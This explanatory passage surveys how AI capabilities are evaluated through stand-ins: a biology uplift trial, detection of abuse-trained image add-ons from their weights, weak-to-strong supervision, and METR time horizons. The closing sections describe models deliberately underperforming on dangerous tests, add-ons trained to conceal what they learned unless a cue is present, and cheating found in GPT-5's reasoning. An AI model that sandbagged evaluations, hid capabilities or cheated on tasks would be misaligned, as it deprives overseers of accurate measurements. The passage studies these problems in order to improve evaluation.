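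*Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026), a survey of open problems from the UK AI Security Institute and MIT, gives two more reasons why a stand-in might mislead. A model may represent the real content differently in its weights, and offenders may adapt models in ways that researchers don't imitate. The survey proposes that authorised organisations repeat stand-in experiments on real material under the UK's testing defence, which is not yet in operation. A few such comparisons could show which stand-ins predict results on real material, much as researchers can test a proxy for race against a small set of true labels.

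### A laboratory trial with a harmless virus

In biology, the usual stand-in is a written test. Leading models outperform experts on several benchmarks of laboratory knowledge, which might mean that a beginner with a chatbot could carry out dangerous procedures. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a laboratory with harmless tasks. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. All of them had internet access, and a randomly chosen half could also use the best models then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety classifiers. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a type that researchers use to carry genes into cells.

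Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%). These numbers are too small to estimate the size of any effect precisely. The 95% interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI reducing the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

Other measures suggest a modest benefit. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the others, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. In an analysis that pooled all the tasks and was designed after the trial, AI made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

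The trial is good evidence that benchmark scores overstated how much mid-2025 models helped beginners in practice. It is weaker evidence about dangerous viruses, for which good public instructions may be harder to find. If so, the models might know less and help less, or people without AI might do so much worse that the models make a larger difference. The trial used a harmless virus, so it can't show which effect is stronger. The participants were beginners, most of them undergraduates, so the trial doesn't measure how much the same models would help a trained biologist. Later models may also help more.

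### Reading the model without producing an image

Another approach is to look for signs of a capability inside the model. People often adapt public image models with a LoRA, a small add-on file that changes some of the weights. Websites that host these files want to identify the ones that somebody trained on abuse images, and they can't do so lawfully by generating pictures. Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation without Generation*, introduced a method for this called Gaussian probing:

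1. Load the add-on into the image model it was made for.
2. Feed in random noise without any text, and run the model's usual steps for refining noise into an image.
3. At each step, record the activations in a chosen layer.
4. Average the activations over all the steps and over many random inputs.
5. Pass this average to a simple classifier trained on labelled add-ons.

With m random inputs ν and T steps, the average is

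Φ = (1/mT) Σⱼ Σₜ H⁽ᵗ⁾(νⱼ)

where H⁽ᵗ⁾ is the list of activations at step t. The process ends before the model converts its internal state into a picture. Since the random inputs come from the same distribution for every add-on, systematic differences in Φ between add-ons for the same image model reflect what each add-on does to it.

Suriyakumar and colleagues tested the method on add-ons for three image models, and it detected every illegal one. The last column of the table adds a calculation of how high the true miss rate could be. If a classifier misses a share m of illegal add-ons, it detects all n in a sample with probability (1 − m)ⁿ. The column gives the m at which this probability is 5%.

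| Image model | Illegal add-ons tested | Detected | Highest plausible miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | 18 | 15% |
| SDXL | 34 | 34 | 8% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 74 | 74 | 4% |

The highest false positive rate was 4.21%, for FLUX add-ons trained on ordinary content. Suppose a website receives 100,000 add-ons, of which 100 are illegal. The classifier would flag all 100 and, at that rate, about 4,200 lawful ones, so only one flag in 43 would be correct. The classifier would still reduce the number of files that need closer inspection by more than 95%.

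Suriyakumar and colleagues warn against treating these results as near-perfect detection in practice, describing them as "evidence of separability under the current data conditions". The lawful add-ons came from a public website and the illegal ones through authorised bodies, so the classifier may have learned some differences in source as well as in content. The false positive rate is also uncertain, because some of the flagged adult-content add-ons may have been trained on abuse material.

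In a separate test on public SDXL add-ons, those for adult content tended to make larger changes to the weights, which a classifier could use as a shortcut. To rule this out, the researchers removed the difference in size. The AUC of a classifier that read the weights directly fell from 0.92 to 0.83 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), while the AUC of Gaussian probing went from 0.92 to 0.94.

Gaussian probing avoids generating illegal images, but it still needs labels. Authorised bodies that could lawfully hold the illegal add-ons kept them and their labels, so the researchers never possessed the add-ons. Similarly, a third party can keep race data and return only the result of an audit. A company without such a partner could not train the classifier.

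Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, tried to do without illegal examples altogether. Their classifier doesn't run the model at all. In an idealised case, an add-on changes a layer's output by

ΔW x = γ (a · x) w

Here x is the layer's input, a determines which inputs trigger the change, w is the direction the add-on puts into the output, and γ is the strength of the change. Singular value decomposition of ΔW recovers w up to its sign and length, whatever the values of γ and a. The classifier takes these directions from several layers as input.

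Africa and colleagues used the apparent age of computer-generated faces as a stand-in for illegal content. A classifier trained on 300 harmless add-ons distinguished those for child, youth and adult faces with an average AUC of 0.993. It made no confident errors on 627 add-ons for unrelated subjects such as birds and buildings. On 270 new add-ons trained on mixtures of adult and child faces, its estimate rose steadily with the share of child faces.

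Their attempt without any labels, which flagged whatever looked unlike earlier add-ons, failed. It recognised textures with an AUC of 0.96 but scored 0.49 for age, no better than chance. As with unsupervised erasure, unusual content is not necessarily important.

Age is also only part of what makes an add-on illegal. A detector trained on age would give a high score to an add-on made from ordinary family portraits, and Africa and colleagues have not tested their detector on illegal add-ons. Gaussian probing has been tested on them, but only on a small sample that outsiders can't examine.

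Both methods detect whether somebody specialised an add-on for certain content. They don't measure what the underlying model can already do, which its developer needs to know before release. Mai and colleagues point out that combining harmless components can also produce illegal material, in which case no single file would look specialised.

### Supervision from a weaker judge

Authorised bodies can hold illegal examples, but when a model's ability exceeds that of every available expert, there may be nobody to supply the labels. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied a version of this problem in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), using a small language model in place of the human judge and a large one in place of the superhuman model. They trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new questions, and trained the large model on those imperfect labels. They then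 measured how much of the large model's advantage survived:

Performance gap recovered = (large model trained on weak labels − small model) / (large model trained on correct labels − small model)

If the small model gets 60% right, and the large model gets 90% right when trained on correct labels and 75% when trained on the small model's labels, the gap recovered is 50%. A result above zero means the large model outperformed the small one. This can happen because the large model learned much of what the task requires in its earlier training, and the labels mainly indicate which task to perform.

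The 2023 experiments used models from the GPT-4 family, with a judge at about GPT-2's level. On standard language tasks, the large model recovered nearly 80% of the gap when training also rewarded it for confidently keeping its own answer where it disagreed with the judge. When the task was to predict which chatbot replies people prefer, ordinary training on a weak judge's labels recovered only about 10%.

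Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur explain part of this in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024). They consider a strong model that learns to weight a fixed set of internal features, which are rich enough to express the correct answer. With enough data, and measuring everything in average squared differences,

strong model's error ≤ judge's error − disagreement between the strong model and the judge

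The strong model learns the answer closest to the judge's, out of those it can express. Suppose the correct answers are (1, 0, 0), the judge gives (1, 0.3, 0.4), and the strong model can express anything whose third number is zero. It learns (1, 0.3, 0). The judge's total squared error is 0.25. The strong model removes 0.16 of that, the part its features can't reproduce, and learns the remaining 0.09 as if it were correct.

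The same thing happens with guessed race when the errors vary with neighbourhood. The problem may grow over time for AI judges. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. They also found that a strong student model gains more from a weak teacher when the two have learned different things.

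*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent method that doesn't need the judge. It searches for a set of labels that are logically consistent and that the model can easily predict from one another, then trains the model on them. On guessing an author's gender from a text, which language models do better than people, the method did about as well as training on true labels. It failed when the model was meant to apply an arbitrary preference, such as favouring poems that mention the sun, because nothing in the model made that distinction stand out.

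The researchers could measure how well these experiments worked because they had the correct answers. Nobody could calculate the gap recovered for an ability that really exceeds human judgement. So the experiments are stand-ins too, and their results predict the real case only if a small model's mistakes resemble human mistakes in the ways that matter.

### Tests that models outgrow

Evaluators can postpone this problem by using tasks whose answers a computer can check. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. According to METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026), most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the horizon doubled every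 four months in METR's original results, and that an update in November added tasks estimated to take people far longer. In that update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

If horizons double every four months, an 8-hour horizon becomes a 32-hour one in eight months. Someone still has to time people on the harder tasks. A forum post, *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialists' work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. By the time the results were ready, the tasks might be too easy for the models.

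Checkable tasks also stand in for work that is harder to judge. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that METR's tasks are cleaner than most real jobs, and that models do substantially worse when people assess their work as a whole than when it is scored automatically. The November update therefore included tasks that require judgement. In one, according to Newsroom America, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

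These results suggest that the people at METR were still competent judges of such work in late 2026. Models are strongest in coding and mathematics, where computers can often check the answers. A weak judge becomes necessary when a model is better than its evaluators at something no computer can check. This may be hard to notice, because an evaluator who fails to recognise good work will give it a low score.

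### Where the analogy with guarded attributes breaks down

A judge's errors can distort an evaluation the way a proxy's errors distort a fairness audit. Suppose a judge answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and an evaluator scores a model by how often it agrees with the judge. A model that is right 95% of the time, with errors unrelated to the judge's, agrees on 77% of the questions. A copy of the judge is right only 80% of the time but agrees on 100%, so the worse model gets the higher raw score.

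If the errors are unrelated and the evaluator knows the judge's accuracy, the correction formula for counting a group's members also works here. It gives (0.77 − 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.2) = 95%, the correct figure. But if a model is right only 75% of the time and makes the same mistake as the judge on 10% of all questions, both are right on 65% of the questions, so they agree on 75%. The formula then gives an accuracy of 92%. To avoid this error, evaluators need judges whose mistakes differ from the model's, and they need some correct answers to check whether the mistakes differ.

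The analogy works less well for what is being measured, because an applicant's race stays the same however a lender learns it, while a model's measured ability depends on the instructions, the tools and the person using it. In the laboratory trial, participants often struggled to get accurate genetic sequences from the models. Another forum post, *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, argues that much of the improvement in AI coding during 2025 came from the software around the models, such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and objects that METR doesn't test those products. If so, the same weights could pass a threshold with one program but not with another.

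A capability in this respect resembles leakage more than it resembles the attribute itself. A better probe may find what another missed, and in the same way the best score that evaluators obtain is only a lower bound on what the model can do:

best score among the methods tried ≤ best score among all possible methods

The theorem on linear guardedness covers every linear probe, but no comparable theorem covers every way of using a language or image model. Creţu and colleagues say their own test has the same limit, because nobody can try every possible input.

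Unlike a fixed list of numbers, a model may also score below its ability on a test, because its training leads it to refuse dangerous requests or because it deliberately underperforms. Such errors would be concentrated in the tests that matter most, and more questions of the same kind would not reveal them. People can also misstate their race, but a lender's audit doesn't usually rely on a single respondent for every answer.

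A model that holds back only on tasks it recognises as dangerous may show its full ability on a stand-in, a harmless task that requires the same skills. Internal evidence may also reveal what ordinary use does not. Africa and colleagues trained 60 add-ons to hide what they had learned unless a particular cue was present. Their classifier still identified the age group of the faces each add-on was trained on, with an average AUC of 0.83, and 0.96 for those trained on children's faces. This is a much simpler case than a language model that hides an ability, because the researchers knew what to look for and had labelled examples of it.

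For language models, evaluators have used other evidence. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how an automated review of GPT-5's written reasoning helped establish that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. The review also found many cases of cheating. METR also asked OpenAI to complete a checklist about the model, and the answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. However, a model's written reasoning may omit what drives its answers, and an outside evaluator may be unable to verify what the developer reports.
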